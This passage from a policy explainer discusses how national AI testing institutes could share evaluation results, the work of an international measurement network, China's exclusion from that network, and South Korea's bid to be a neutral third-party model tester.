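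Some regulators also rely on each other's reviews. Since 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has offered a faster review for drugs that a trusted foreign agency has already approved, though it still makes the final decision. AI agencies could do the same with test results. If the British institute had tested a model for hacking skills, the EU AI Office could accept the measurements and decide for itself whether the risk was tolerable. Developers would avoid repeating the same tests, and small countries would get evidence they couldn't afford to produce.

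### What can the AI institutes do together?

AI's closest equivalent to either body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and took its present name after a meeting in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator.

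The network published its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how outside testers should choose existing tests, get a model to perform at its best and check the automatic grading. It doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, or how to interpret results. A licensing agency would need all of these, but the network has at least started with a part of testing its members could agree on. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says further guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

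The network could therefore become something like the drug regulators' council within a few years. It is much further from being like the Basel Committee, whose members can order a bank to raise capital, because most of the AI institutes can't order a company to do anything. The EU AI Office can, so it could be the first to use shared test methods. Germany decided in June to create an institute, but hasn't settled what will happen when its researchers find a serious risk, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026).

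China's regulators belong to both the Basel Committee and the drug council, but China has no seat in the AI network. Adding it would be awkward because American officials say they take part partly to "counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). But an open-weight standard that doesn't cover Chinese developers would miss some of the most capable open-weight models.

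*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers three possible groups: the countries that signed a 2024 declaration on AI in Seoul, a group including both the United States and China, and a group open to the whole world. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a body led by the United States that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Neither government has to accept such a plan, and China may not want to join a body led by its main rival.

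Existing international agreements don't fill the gap. The Council of Europe's AI treaty states general principles and lets each country choose how to apply them to private companies, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss it, but neither can inspect a developer. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a body that would set standards, help countries meet them and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper also raises the possibility of limiting access to powerful AI technology in countries with inadequate rules. That would give a country without its own AI industry a reason to comply, but would put much less pressure on China, which builds its own models.

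If the United States and China won't let each other inspect their models, a third country might test them for both. South Korea hopes to do this, according to *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026). Both countries would have to trust the tester with their most valuable models, and South Korea would need far more staff. Its institute has six technical evaluators, compared with 34 in the United States and 200 in Britain, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026).
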